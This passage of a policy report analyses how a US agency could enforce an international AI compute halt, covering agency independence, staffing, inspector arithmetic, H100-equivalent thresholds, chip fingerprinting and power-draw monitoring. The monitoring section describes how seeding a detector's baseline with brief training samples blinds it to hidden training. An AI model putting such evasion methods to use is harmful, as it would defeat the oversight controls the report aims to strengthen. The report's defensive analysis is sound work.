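A compute authority under a halt could meet the same fate even without an instruction to promote AI, because it would hold the country's best computers. The military and the national laboratories would want time on them, and Congress might start to judge the authority by how much useful computing it supplied. It took twenty years for outsiders to stop trusting the AEC's safety judgments, but China would have good reason to ask from the first inspection whether the body certifying American compliance was also running American computers. A simple precaution is to put the chips and the inspectors in different organisations at the outset, rather than separate them later.

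### Protection from the president

A commission's independence has usually depended on a clause that lets the president remove members only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that clause for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935. In 2020 it struck down the same protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so a compute authority with one head can't have that protection.

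*Trump v. Slaughter* also put the rule for commissions in question. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging any misconduct. That September the Supreme Court let him keep her out of office during the case and agreed to consider whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. At oral argument in December 2025, most of the conservative majority seemed to favour the president. Whether Congress can still write a for-cause removal clause for a new commission depends on the final judgment.

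A drafter would be unwise to rest the design on such a clause. The Court has hinted at an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its unusual history and structure, but a body that seizes servers and fines their owners looks much more like an ordinary law enforcement agency. Such clauses have also done little lately to keep agencies independent. In June 2025 Trump also removed a member of the NRC, and the chairman of the FTC, the agency in the 1935 case, now helps run a White House task force.

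If the president can dismiss its members at will, a commission loses much of its advantage over a single administrator and is still slowed by having to vote. Its members can still catch one another's mistakes, and a member in the minority can publish a dissent, though the president could then dismiss that member.

Besides giving the authority fixed duties to register clusters, Congress could make neglect harder by funding it for several years at a time or requiring it to report missed deadlines to the committees that oversee it. A requirement to explain a dismissal in advance is a weaker safeguard. Trump removed about seventeen inspectors general in January 2025 without the 30 days' notice required by law. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

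Independence would guard against a president who stays in the treaty but quietly tells the authority to go easy on a favoured company. No commission could stop a president who wanted to leave the treaty, which he could probably do openly. Statutory duties address that kind of quiet interference fairly directly, because a court or a congressional committee can see whether the authority has carried them out.

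### How long it takes to start

Britain had to build a national system for tracking nuclear material after it gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave the European Union and Euratom. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, had checked civil nuclear material in Britain for decades. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the country's nuclear safety regulator, had to take over those checks.

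The original target was March 2019, two years later. In late 2017 ONR told members of Parliament that it could not match Euratom's standard by then. It would first aim for a basic system that met Britain's international obligations, and improve it afterwards. Parliament passed the enabling act in June 2018. ONR started with only a handful of safeguards staff, so it had to recruit and train inspectors while a contractor built new accounting software. A risk register leaked in the spring of 2018 listed both jobs among the most serious risks. Early official estimates of the set-up cost were about £10 million, far less than the price of a single large data centre, so a lack of money doesn't seem to have caused the delay.

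Repeated delays to Brexit gave ONR another 21 months, and it took over on 31 December 2020. The whole process lasted 45 months, more than eleven times the 120 days the draft treaty allows. ONR spent the last part waiting for Brexit, so a fairer figure is two years for a basic version, which is still six times the treaty's limit.

ONR had an easier task than a compute authority would. It knew every important site, the operators already kept accounts to Euratom's rules, and ONR's safety inspectors already visited them. Nobody had to move any plutonium. But ONR was not working in an emergency, when governments can act faster.

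The United States set up new agencies quickly after the attacks of September 2001. Congress gave the new Transportation Security Administration one year to replace private airport screeners with federal ones, and it met the deadline by hiring tens of thousands of people. The cost of one recruiting contract rose from $104 million to $741 million. The Department of Homeland Security was set up even faster. President Bush signed the law on 25 November 2002, and most of the department's 22 agencies had joined by 1 March 2003, 96 days later. Those agencies mostly kept doing their old jobs under a new name, and the department spent years getting them to work together.

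The new bodies that opened in under or just over 120 days were the ones that took over existing staff. Britain's regulator had to build expertise, which took years even with a short list of sites. A compute authority could therefore open on time if Congress staffed it with people already doing similar work, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security's chip specialists and the accountants who run the nuclear database, but would be unlikely to if it had to recruit from scratch. The obvious core of the new authority would be whichever office is already tracking the largest clusters when the treaty takes effect.

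## Which agency could enforce it?

A compute authority that opened with borrowed staff would have only as much enforcement power as those staff brought with them. Chip consolidation needs investigators who can search a building and arrest its owner, inspectors who can count chips, offices near chip owners, secure trucks, guarded buildings and money. No candidate agency has all of these. BIS has suitable police powers but only about 300 enforcement posts to cover the whole world. The Energy Department has guards, trucks and a huge budget, but very little power over other people's property.

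### What each candidate has now

| Candidate | Enacted budget | People | Police powers | Sites and transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS (Commerce) | $235 million, fiscal 2026 | 299 enforcement posts, fiscal 2026 | Search, seizure and arrest for export offences | Enforcement offices in about 12 American cities |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (Energy) | About $24 billion, fiscal 2024 | About 2,000 federal staff and 60,000 contractors, 2025 | Arrest, to protect nuclear sites and government property | Laboratories, weapons plants and armed convoys |
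| Defense Threat Reduction Agency (Defense) | More than $1 billion, fiscal 2024 | About 2,000, military and civilian, mid-2020s | None in civilian law enforcement | Military bases and transport |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | About $944 million, fiscal 2025 | About 2,280 posts, fiscal 2026 | Inspections, orders and fines | Regional offices, and inspectors based at reactors |
| State's arms-control bureau | Part of State's budget | A few hundred before the 2025 merger | None | None for this work |
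| Compute authority | None until Congress votes it | Whoever transfers in | Whatever Congress grants | None yet |

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS's special agents carry firearms, demand records, seize goods, execute warrants and make arrests, but only to enforce export law. A university that hid forty servers and never sent one abroad would have broken no export rule, so BIS would have no case. Congress could add treaty violations to the offences these agents investigate, which would be much quicker than building a new police force.

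The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few agents to take on the extra work. Most of its field offices had about 10 to 12 in July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS budget would mean more outreach, enforcement* (2025). The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* counts offices in 12 American cities. Together, these figures imply roughly 130 agents nationwide. Agents already had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, far more than at comparable agencies, according to the bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

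The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had a 2024 budget about a hundred times what BIS received for 2026. For fiscal 2026, the White House requested about $30 billion for the NNSA, including money from a separate budget law. The NNSA's Office of Secure Transportation moves warheads and plutonium by road in armoured trailers. It had a few hundred armed federal agents in the mid-2020s and a budget of about $350 million in fiscal 2024.

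Those agents, and the guards at the weapons sites, can make arrests. But the Atomic Energy Act limits that power to protecting government property in the department's care and enforcing nuclear law, so they couldn't enter a private warehouse to look for undeclared chips. Energy is much better suited to guarding chips than to searching for them. If the government bought the chips and Energy took custody, the same guards could arrest anyone who stole them.

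The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's main advantage is its experience with foreign inspectors. It escorted Russian teams under the New START nuclear treaty, which allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Those inspections stopped in March 2020 and the treaty expired in February 2026, so some of that experience is getting old. The Posse Comitatus Act keeps soldiers out of civilian searches and arrests unless Congress makes an exception. One exception covers emergencies involving nuclear material, when the Attorney General can ask the Defense Department for help, including with arrests. Congress could write a similar exception into a chip law, though many legislators would hesitate to send troops into a university.

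The NRC stations at least two inspectors at most nuclear power plants, and they can go anywhere on the site without notice. It refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department. Its heavy staff losses since 2024 count against it, but its arrangement with the states could be a useful model. About 40 states have agreed to license and inspect most of the hospitals, universities and small firms that use radioactive material. A chip agency could pay the same state inspectors to count servers at sites such as hospitals. It would need the states' consent, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress can't compel state officers to run a federal programme.

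State's arms-control bureau has diplomats and technical advisers but no domestic field offices. The department's Diplomatic Security Service has about 2,000 armed agents, but they protect diplomats and investigate passport and visa fraud. State could report to the treaty body with its current staff, but it could not search for chips.

### What BIS has done about AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the only candidate with a record of enforcing rules on AI chips, and that record is mixed. Its largest chip-smuggling case came in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Even in that case, BIS was only the "co-lead" investigative agency, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

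BIS investigations led to 65 convictions of people and companies in fiscal 2025, and BIS made 232 seizures. Many of the convictions involved stolen cars, guns for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and drones for drug smugglers rather than chips. If BIS led a chip programme, some of its agents would still have to work on cases like these and would not be available to the programme.

BIS's fines look more impressive. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony as head of BIS, Kessler (2026) said that total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The 2025 total included $108 million from administrative cases, of which $95 million came from a single settlement with Cadence, which makes chip-design software. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, $252 million. These are real achievements, but both companies are large, easy to find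 and keen to settle, unlike someone holding forty smuggled servers at an unmarked address.

BIS officers visit buyers overseas to check that American goods are where they should be. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, and its own export control officers did about 88 per cent of them. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) put the number of officers at 12 that June, or about 135 checks each for the year. By July 2026 BIS had 25 officers abroad, and it has asked for 65.

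Checks in China are much rarer. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) compared 642 checks in China and Hong Kong from fiscal years 2020 to 2024 with 9.3 million exports. That is about one check for every 14,600 exports, although most of those exports were presumably harmless.

The failures in follow-up are more worrying for a chip register. Of the 642 checks, 99 stayed open in BIS's case system for months or years. Nobody had carried out 23 of them. Of the other 76, 13 involved Chinese parties that belonged on a watch list but weren't on it, and five should have led to an investigation but hadn't. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the software can't alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations, but an agency that lost track of 15 per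 cent of 642 checks would need new software, and probably new supervisors, before it took on thousands of clusters.

A month earlier, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) had reported related problems in how BIS picked shipments to check, recorded the results and pursued likely violators. That audit covers exports to Russia and Belarus.

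BIS has also weakened some of its own rules by accident. In January 2025, after Huawei had used a front company to order what may have been millions of chips, BIS required chip factories such as TSMC to presume that an advanced chip needs an export licence unless they can show otherwise. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) that the presumption stopped working when BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide licensing scheme that the requirement depended on. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule, which came some 18 months after that announcement, narrows the ways a factory can rebut the presumption. BIS therefore seems to have accepted at least part of the criticism.

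### Posts, people and money

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) shows that BIS's enforcement side grew from 171 funded posts in fiscal 2013 to 247 in fiscal 2024. Funded posts are not always filled, however, and about 9 per cent of BIS's posts were vacant at the end of 2024. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

Many employees then left BIS. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report in Transport Topics, cites federal personnel figures showing that the bureau had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a fall of 19 per cent. Many of those who left worked on licensing and rule-writing. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Warren asked BIS how many people had left since January 2025. The loss of roughly 20 per cent mentioned in her letter is for the whole Commerce Department.

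BIS has been hiring again, mostly for enforcement, and aimed to bring in 100 more staff by July 2026. Congress has also funded BIS fairly generously, though never at the level the administration's recent budgets requested.

| Fiscal year | Requested for BIS | Proposed by committees | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $303 million, 830 posts | – | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million, 1,077 posts | House $450 million, Senate draft $414.2 million | Nothing by 5 December 2026 |

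The House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS minibus summary* gives the enacted figure, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* gives the 2027 request. The proposals are in the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Within the BIS totals, Kessler wants enforcement funding to grow from $122 million to $301 million and enforcement posts from 299 to 669.

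None of the 2027 money is certain. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, and another extension looks more likely than a full budget, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. Stopgap laws normally hold agencies to the previous year's spending, so most of the new agents would have to wait. If Congress misses the deadline, federal funding will lapse for the third time in 2026. A lapse during a 120-day consolidation would be serious for any lead agency, since even the NNSA sent home about 1,400 federal staff in the 2025 shutdown.

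An agency can also receive less money than Congress approved. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million of emergency money from BIS, 10.5 per cent of its budget. The Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes objections from both parties. Susan Collins and Patty Murray, who led the Senate Appropriations Committee, questioned whether the budget office could legally accept only part of the emergency funding in the law. Warren and five other Democrats called the decision "illegal and reckless".

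Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The 2025 figures roughly support him, since that year's $324 million in fines is slightly more than the enforcement budget he wants. But revenue from fines would be a bad way to judge a chip programme. Owners who declared their clusters on time would pay no fines, and an office under pressure to cover its costs would pursue cloud companies and ignore clusters in university basements.

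BIS has also changed how it deals with the companies it regulates. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, published in November by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes Commerce as emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* adds that government training and outreach have slowed. BIS still answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, nearly 5,000 more than the year before, though some of the increase may come from people who would previously have attended a seminar.

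Small owners would already be wary of asking for help with their declarations from the agency that searches for hidden clusters, and a reputation for record fines would make them warier. If BIS ran the chip programme, it would probably need a separate help desk whose staff did not report callers' mistakes to its enforcement agents.

### How many inspectors?

A simple formula gives the number of inspectors a first round of visits would take:

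inspectors = (sites × team size × days per site) ÷ working days available

If 2,000 sites each needed a team of four for three days, the inspections would take 24,000 person-days, or 300 inspectors working for 80 days. BIS had 299 positions for all its enforcement worldwide in fiscal 2026.

Those inputs are only illustrative, but some can be improved. The 120 days in MIRI's draft contain about 85 weekdays, so 80 working days is reasonable after subtracting holidays and a little training. The overseas checks are a useful guide to the number of days per site. An officer who does 135 checks in a 240-day working year spends about 1.8 days on each, including travel and paperwork. That is probably about right for a small cluster, where one person can read every serial number in an afternoon. A hall with 10,000 chips would need a bigger team for longer.

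The number of sites is the least certain input, because nobody has a list of them. In 2025 the standard American classification of universities put 187 in its top research category. Ten clusters at each would make 1,870, not counting those at companies or hospitals. The table uses 20,000 small clusters to show the effect of a much larger number.

| Case | Sites | Team | Days per site | Working days | Inspectors |
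|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2,000 | 4 | 3 | 80 | 300 |
| Large sites only | 200 | 8 | 5 | 80 | 100 |
| Small clusters within 120 days | 20,000 | 1 | 1.8 | 80 | 450 |
| Small clusters over two years | 20,000 | 1 | 1.8 | 480 | 75 |

How large the agency must be depends heavily on the schedule. Visiting every small cluster within the 120 days would take 450 people, on top of 100 for the large sites. MIRI's planning table leaves the smallest clusters until the second year. A much smaller agency could meet that schedule, because the 100 inspectors could finish the large sites and then work through the small ones in about 360 more working days.

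The formula does not count officials stationed permanently at the big data centres. Keeping one official on duty around the clock takes about five staff, allowing for leave. Keeping two on duty at each of 50 sites would therefore take 500 people, more than any row in the table, for as long as the halt lasted. At BIS's 2026 cost of about $408,000 per enforcement post, they would cost about $204 million a year. That is nearly all of BIS's current budget but less than 1 per cent of the NNSA's.

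Commercial carriers could move the hardware. If each of the 20,000 small clusters had three eight-chip servers and a truck carried 40 servers, the move would take 1,500 truckloads, or about 19 a day for 80 working days. A full truck would hold around $10 million of chips at 2025 prices. Carriers already handle cargo of that value, with escorts and insurance. The NNSA's convoys would provide more security than necessary, and they are needed to transport warheads.

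Finding somewhere to run the servers is harder. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 60,000 of them would need around 600 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station. Energy and Defense have many guarded buildings, but hardly any have that much spare electricity and cooling. They could store the machines switched off, but the owners would then lose the remote access described in MIRI's draft. Most small clusters would probably have to go to commercial data centres that already have the power, with government guards or monitors on site.

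### Borrowing other people's agents

A lead agency with few agents of its own would have to borrow some, most obviously from the FBI, which has field offices across the country. The House committee's figures imply an FBI budget of about $10.6 billion for fiscal 2026, about 45 times that of BIS. Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, already investigates illegal exports and can use customs powers to search goods at the border. The US Marshals Service, with a budget of about $1.7 billion, carries out court orders, stores seized property and can deputise officers from other agencies.

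A lead agency can usually borrow investigators in one of two ways. It can hand a case to another agency, which then pays for the investigation and decides how to run it. Or it can pay for the other agency's staff under the Economy Act, which lets one agency buy services from another at actual cost if the other can spare them. The Defense Department also normally charges for supporting civilian police, though it can waive the charge when the work doubles as military training. At BIS's cost per post, a hundred FBI agents would cost about $41 million a year, or 17 per cent of BIS's 2026 budget. A weak agency would therefore need extra money before it could borrow many people.

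Agencies that lend staff also change their priorities. In October 2025 Senator Mark Warner released FBI figures showing that nearly a quarter of the bureau's agents were working on immigration enforcement. Homeland Security Investigations moved many of its agents to the same work that year. Both agencies still considered smuggling important, but the president had given them more urgent work. A chip programme could lose its borrowed agents just as quickly.

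Even when agents on loan stay, their home agency's goals can conflict with the treaty. An FBI agent who wants a conviction may prefer to leave a hidden cluster running for a month to find more suspects, but the treaty requires it to be switched off. A temporary freeze on the hardware, which could also be used when the lead agency is slow to act, would stop the computing while the FBI kept the case. The freeze might tip off some suspects, but leaving the cluster running is the more serious risk.

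Congress can make help from other agencies more dependable by requiring it by law. The chemical weapons act, for example, requires an FBI agent on every inspection of a private plant. A chip law could set a minimum number of agents for the first 120 days, pay for them in advance and forbid the lending agency to reassign them without telling Congress. Naming a second lending agency would also help, in case the first had an emergency.

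The Marshals are the most reliable agency to borrow staff from for seizures, because federal law requires them to carry out court orders. An agency with a warrant would not have to persuade them that its case was important. But a judge needs evidence before signing a warrant, and marshals would not normally look for clusters. Someone else would have to find a cluster first, and BIS's field offices had only about 130 agents in 2025 who could do that.

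## Which agency understands the chips?

An agent who finds a rack of servers in a warehouse has to work out whether the treaty covers them. No single agency knows enough to do this for every machine. BIS can classify a chip from its data sheet, and the Energy Department's laboratories run some of the world's largest computers, but the government's AI centre has barely worked on hardware. The companies that design the chips know more than BIS or the laboratories.

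### From data sheet to H100-equivalents

Scher and colleagues accept that there is no clear division between AI chips and other advanced chips. Their draft therefore adds up the computing power and memory of any hardware that could train or run AI, which might include a room full of gaming graphics cards. An official needs to know each chip's speed and memory, which manufacturers normally publish.

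The conversion uses total processing performance (TPP), as the export rules do. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. (The draft also gives 15,824 as the combined speed of 16 H100s in trillions of operations a second. This is a coincidence, and it will probably confuse somebody.)

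Suppose a physics department has three servers with eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips in each. An A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The department's total is:

24 × 4,992 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 7.6 H100-equivalents

That is less than half the threshold of 16. But Nvidia sold the A100 with either 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, and 24 of the larger version exceed the draft's separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

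| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Memory | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 A100s, 40 GB version | 7.6 | 960 GB | No |
| 24 A100s, 80 GB version | 7.6 | 1,920 GB | Yes, because of memory |
| 18 Google TPU v6e chips | 16.7 | 576 GB | Yes, because of computing power |
| One Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | 182 | About 13,400 GB | Yes, on both counts |

Nvidia's data sheets also list a speed twice as high for calculations that can skip some of the zeros. The draft's formula excludes that higher speed, and an official who used it by mistake would put the physics department at 15.1 instead of 7.6.

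Somebody also has to read the switch settings and trace the cables to apply the draft's 25-gigabit rule on linked machines. Link speed matters because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, one full exchange is 140 gigabytes, which takes about 45 seconds at 25 gigabits a second. Sending a chatbot's replies to its users takes almost no capacity by comparison.

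*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using this difference. Inspectors could allow, say, 128 chips to have fast links to each other but only a slow connection to the outside, enough for text but not for training updates. A competent network engineer could check this setup. The setup would become less reliable if developers found ways to train with much smaller updates.

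### Telling one board from another

An owner who wants to hide a chip could put its label on a cheaper board. Chips also carry secret cryptographic keys that can identify them electronically, but an expert with the right lab equipment may be able to extract a key and put it in a decoy.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tested a way to recognise the chip itself. A program makes the processing units inside a chip race to increase a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units reach the counter, and that order is the chip's fingerprint. The test used 24 H200s rented from a cloud service and ran the program 480 times, at about three seconds a run. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and using the better of two runs identified it in every case.

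This is promising, but 24 chips is a tiny sample. At the single-run error rate, a hall of 10,000 chips would produce about 120 wrong answers each round, and the rate would probably rise with more chips to tell apart. Tee and Happel haven't yet shown that fingerprints stay the same after a truck journey or a change in temperature. Their method also assumes that somebody records each fingerprint before the chip is sold. For chips already in use, inspectors would have to record it at the first inspection, so the method would miss any earlier swap.

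Inspectors don't have to test every chip on every visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, proposes checking random samples from manufacture to destruction. But detecting a small loss takes a large sample. If somebody has taken 16 chips from a hall of 10,000, an inspector who checks 50 at random has about an 8 per cent chance of noticing. A 95 per cent chance would require checking about 1,700. The agency therefore needs statisticians as well as engineers.

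### Idle, busy or destroyed

A chip that is switched off is easy to recognise because it draws no power, but it is harder to tell whether a running chip is idle, answering users' questions or secretly training a model. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program trained on the patterns of idling and answering questions flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

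At that rate, 10,000 chips would set off about 27,000 false alarms a day, so the agency would need a good way to combine signals before sending anyone to look. The test also used a small model on a single chip.

Kimpson found a more serious weakness in the recordings the program uses to learn what is normal. When he added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. It still flagged undisguised training, so it would pass a simple test. An owner who slipped in ninety seconds of training at the right moment could defeat the monitor for months. The agency's staff would have to understand the method well enough to control those recordings themselves.

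Destroying chips requires less scientific knowledge, but an inspector must check that the processor is still on the board before the board goes into the shredder, because a repair shop can move a processor to a new board. The Department of Energy already has a form for scrapping its own equipment, the *General Destruction Certificate*, which records the model, the property number and the person who did or watched the work. The form also lets the signer confirm destruction by photograph, video or "verbal or email correspondence", but a treaty partner would be unlikely to accept an email as proof.

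### BIS and the standards institute

BIS probably knows best which chips count. It wrote the TPP measure into the export rules, and it has already seen designers work around a threshold. Its 2022 controls covered only chips with very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower links for China. BIS replaced that definition with a simpler one in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023). Designers could respond the same way to the treaty's 25-gigabit limit, and BIS's engineers would probably anticipate it.

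Their experience is mostly with exports, though. The licensing rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require applicants to report the total TPP of the AI chips they want to ship and to attach a purchase order. BIS has no such file on a server shipped from California to a university in Ohio. The bureau has also recently lost staff on the side that classifies chips.

Congress would put the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) in charge of several new tasks. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's measurement agency. Its official tasks are to test AI models, make voluntary agreements with developers and help write standards, none of which involves counting or identifying chips. CAISSI is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by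 foreign governments, a duty that would be awkward to combine with hosting Chinese inspectors.

It is also tiny and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an earlier report that three senior officials would move there. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) includes a plan to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, if Congress agrees.

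The rest of NIST is more relevant. It has specialists in measuring semiconductors, and it already runs a programme in which private laboratories test cryptographic hardware against federal standards. It could have laboratories test fingerprinting software or current probes in a similar way. Inspectors from two rival countries would need an agreed test with a known error rate, and NIST's staff know how to write one. However, the administration asked for $729 million for NIST's laboratories for 2027, down from $844 million in 2026.

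### The laboratories and the intelligence agencies

The Energy Department has people who run very large clusters every day. Its supercomputers include Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and El Capitan at Livermore, each with tens of thousands of accelerators. Most of those accelerators come from AMD or Intel, so the staff also know hardware other than Nvidia's. They would notice a cooling system too big for the declared number of chips, or a network far faster than the stated work requires.

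The Energy Department would also be one of the largest owners to declare its chips. Its El Capitan supercomputer alone has about 44,000 AMD processors, each roughly equal to an H100. The department's staff shouldn't certify their own machine, but they could easily inspect a cloud company's.

Defense's engineers have spent years keeping counterfeit parts out of weapons, and that experience helps in spotting relabelled boards. The intelligence agencies are better at finding undeclared sites. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect national intelligence services to look for cheating and report it to an international body, much as they do with nuclear technology.

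Those agencies should probably not design the monitoring equipment, because China would suspect them of hiding a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie note that the National Security Agency has been suspected of weakening two American encryption standards. Having NIST design the equipment would not remove the suspicion, since NIST published both standards. Aarne and Petrie recommend a detailed international review in which the designers justify every choice. An unclassified laboratory could do that more easily than a spy agency.

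### What the manufacturers know

The agency can most quickly estimate how many chips are missing from the register by comparing it with the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers. These records become less reliable each time the chips are resold. The agency would want a legal right to demand records from every seller and owner, because voluntary requests take time and can be refused.

It should also avoid relying on one company's figures. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, so its production records are a good check on Nvidia's. Memory makers' sales records can provide another check. An H100 uses five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a large gap between the number of stacks sold and the number needed for the reported chips would need explaining.

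Design details are harder to get from anyone but the chip's designer. Tee and Happel developed their fingerprint by trial and error because Nvidia keeps the inner workings of its chips secret, and they say proprietary knowledge would greatly help in testing the fingerprint's security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes meters built into chips to count their operations, which it rates as the most technically ambitious kind of monitoring. An agency could hardly add such a meter without the designer's help, but it could at least have outside engineers test what the designer supplies.

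### Hire, borrow or ask a committee

The agency does not need all of this expertise at once. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most of the more technical methods need years of research. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could not reliably verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. In the first 120 days, the agency mostly needs people who can read data sheets and serial numbers. It will need experts in current signals and tamper-proof hardware for as long as the halt lasts.

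Permanent staff are the best long-term answer, since someone inside the agency has to know when an outside expert is wrong. But recruiting them is slow. The government can't match the pay of a successful chip company, and an engineer from Nvidia would normally have to sell any Nvidia shares before working on decisions that affect their price.

Borrowing staff is faster than hiring them. Federal law lets agencies take staff on loan from universities and national laboratories for up to two years, with a possible extension. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest-researcher arrangements alongside ordinary federal jobs. Thirty laboratory engineers on loan could train a much larger group of inspectors in the weeks before a treaty took effect. Their laboratories would want them back, so the agency would have to hire replacements before the loans ended.

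Industry committees cost the least. In June 2026 Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim introduced a bill on BIS licensing that would create new technical advisory committees for chips, AI and other technologies. Members would sign non-disclosure agreements and give up their seats every three years (Bennet 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). BIS has used such committees for decades. They are good at pointing out that a definition accidentally covers medical scanners, or that next year's chips will make a threshold obsolete. But a committee that meets every three months would meet only once or twice during the consolidation, and its members couldn't inspect a competitor's data centre.

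### How nuclear safeguards use laboratories

Nuclear safeguards are a good model for using experts without putting them in charge. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gets much of its technology from national laboratories. Los Alamos has trained IAEA inspectors in measuring nuclear material since 1980, and Brookhaven manages much of the technical help the United States gives the agency.

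Laboratories in several countries also analyse samples that IAEA inspectors collect. The IAEA codes the samples so that the analysts don't know which site they came from. The laboratories report what is in the samples, and the IAEA decides what the results mean and whether to inspect the site again. Only its board can formally find a country in breach. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise pays the Department of Energy's laboratories for research and analysis but issues the licences itself.

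A chip agency could copy this fairly closely. Livermore or Oak Ridge could receive a recording of a chip's power use, without the owner's name, and report whether it looked like training. The lead agency would then decide whether to freeze the cluster, and its own officials would have to defend that decision in court. The laboratories could also help this way even if Energy did not lead the programme. The agency would still need a few engineers of its own able to question a laboratory's report. It should also send some recordings to a second laboratory that doesn't know the first one's answer.

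## Would courts defer to the agency?

Officials who freeze a cluster on a laboratory's advice may later have to defend the decision to a judge. How much the judge defers to them depends on the kind of question. Suppose the agency orders an owner to register two racks of servers in separate rooms as one cluster. Whether the word "connected" in the statute covers them is a question of law. Whether the cable between them carries more than 25 gigabits a second is a technical question. Whether leaving them out would damage the treaty with China is a judgment about foreign affairs and security. American courts used to defer to agencies on all three, but since 2024 they have owed agencies much less deference on questions of law.

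### Reading the statute

For forty years, *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984) required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered, even if another reading seemed better. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge by fishing companies to a regulation from the National Marine Fisheries Service, which is part of the Commerce Department. Six justices relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. The act requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law", so a judge must now find and apply the best reading of a statute.

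Agencies keep two advantages. First, a judge can still give an agency's reading of a law some weight if it is persuasive, under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). The weight depends on how thorough and well reasoned the reading is, and on whether the agency has kept to it. A reading is especially useful to a court if it dates from about the time Congress passed the law and the agency has never changed it. A chip agency would therefore gain by publishing its full definitions and reasons at the outset. Keeping them the same would be harder, because the hardware changes so quickly.

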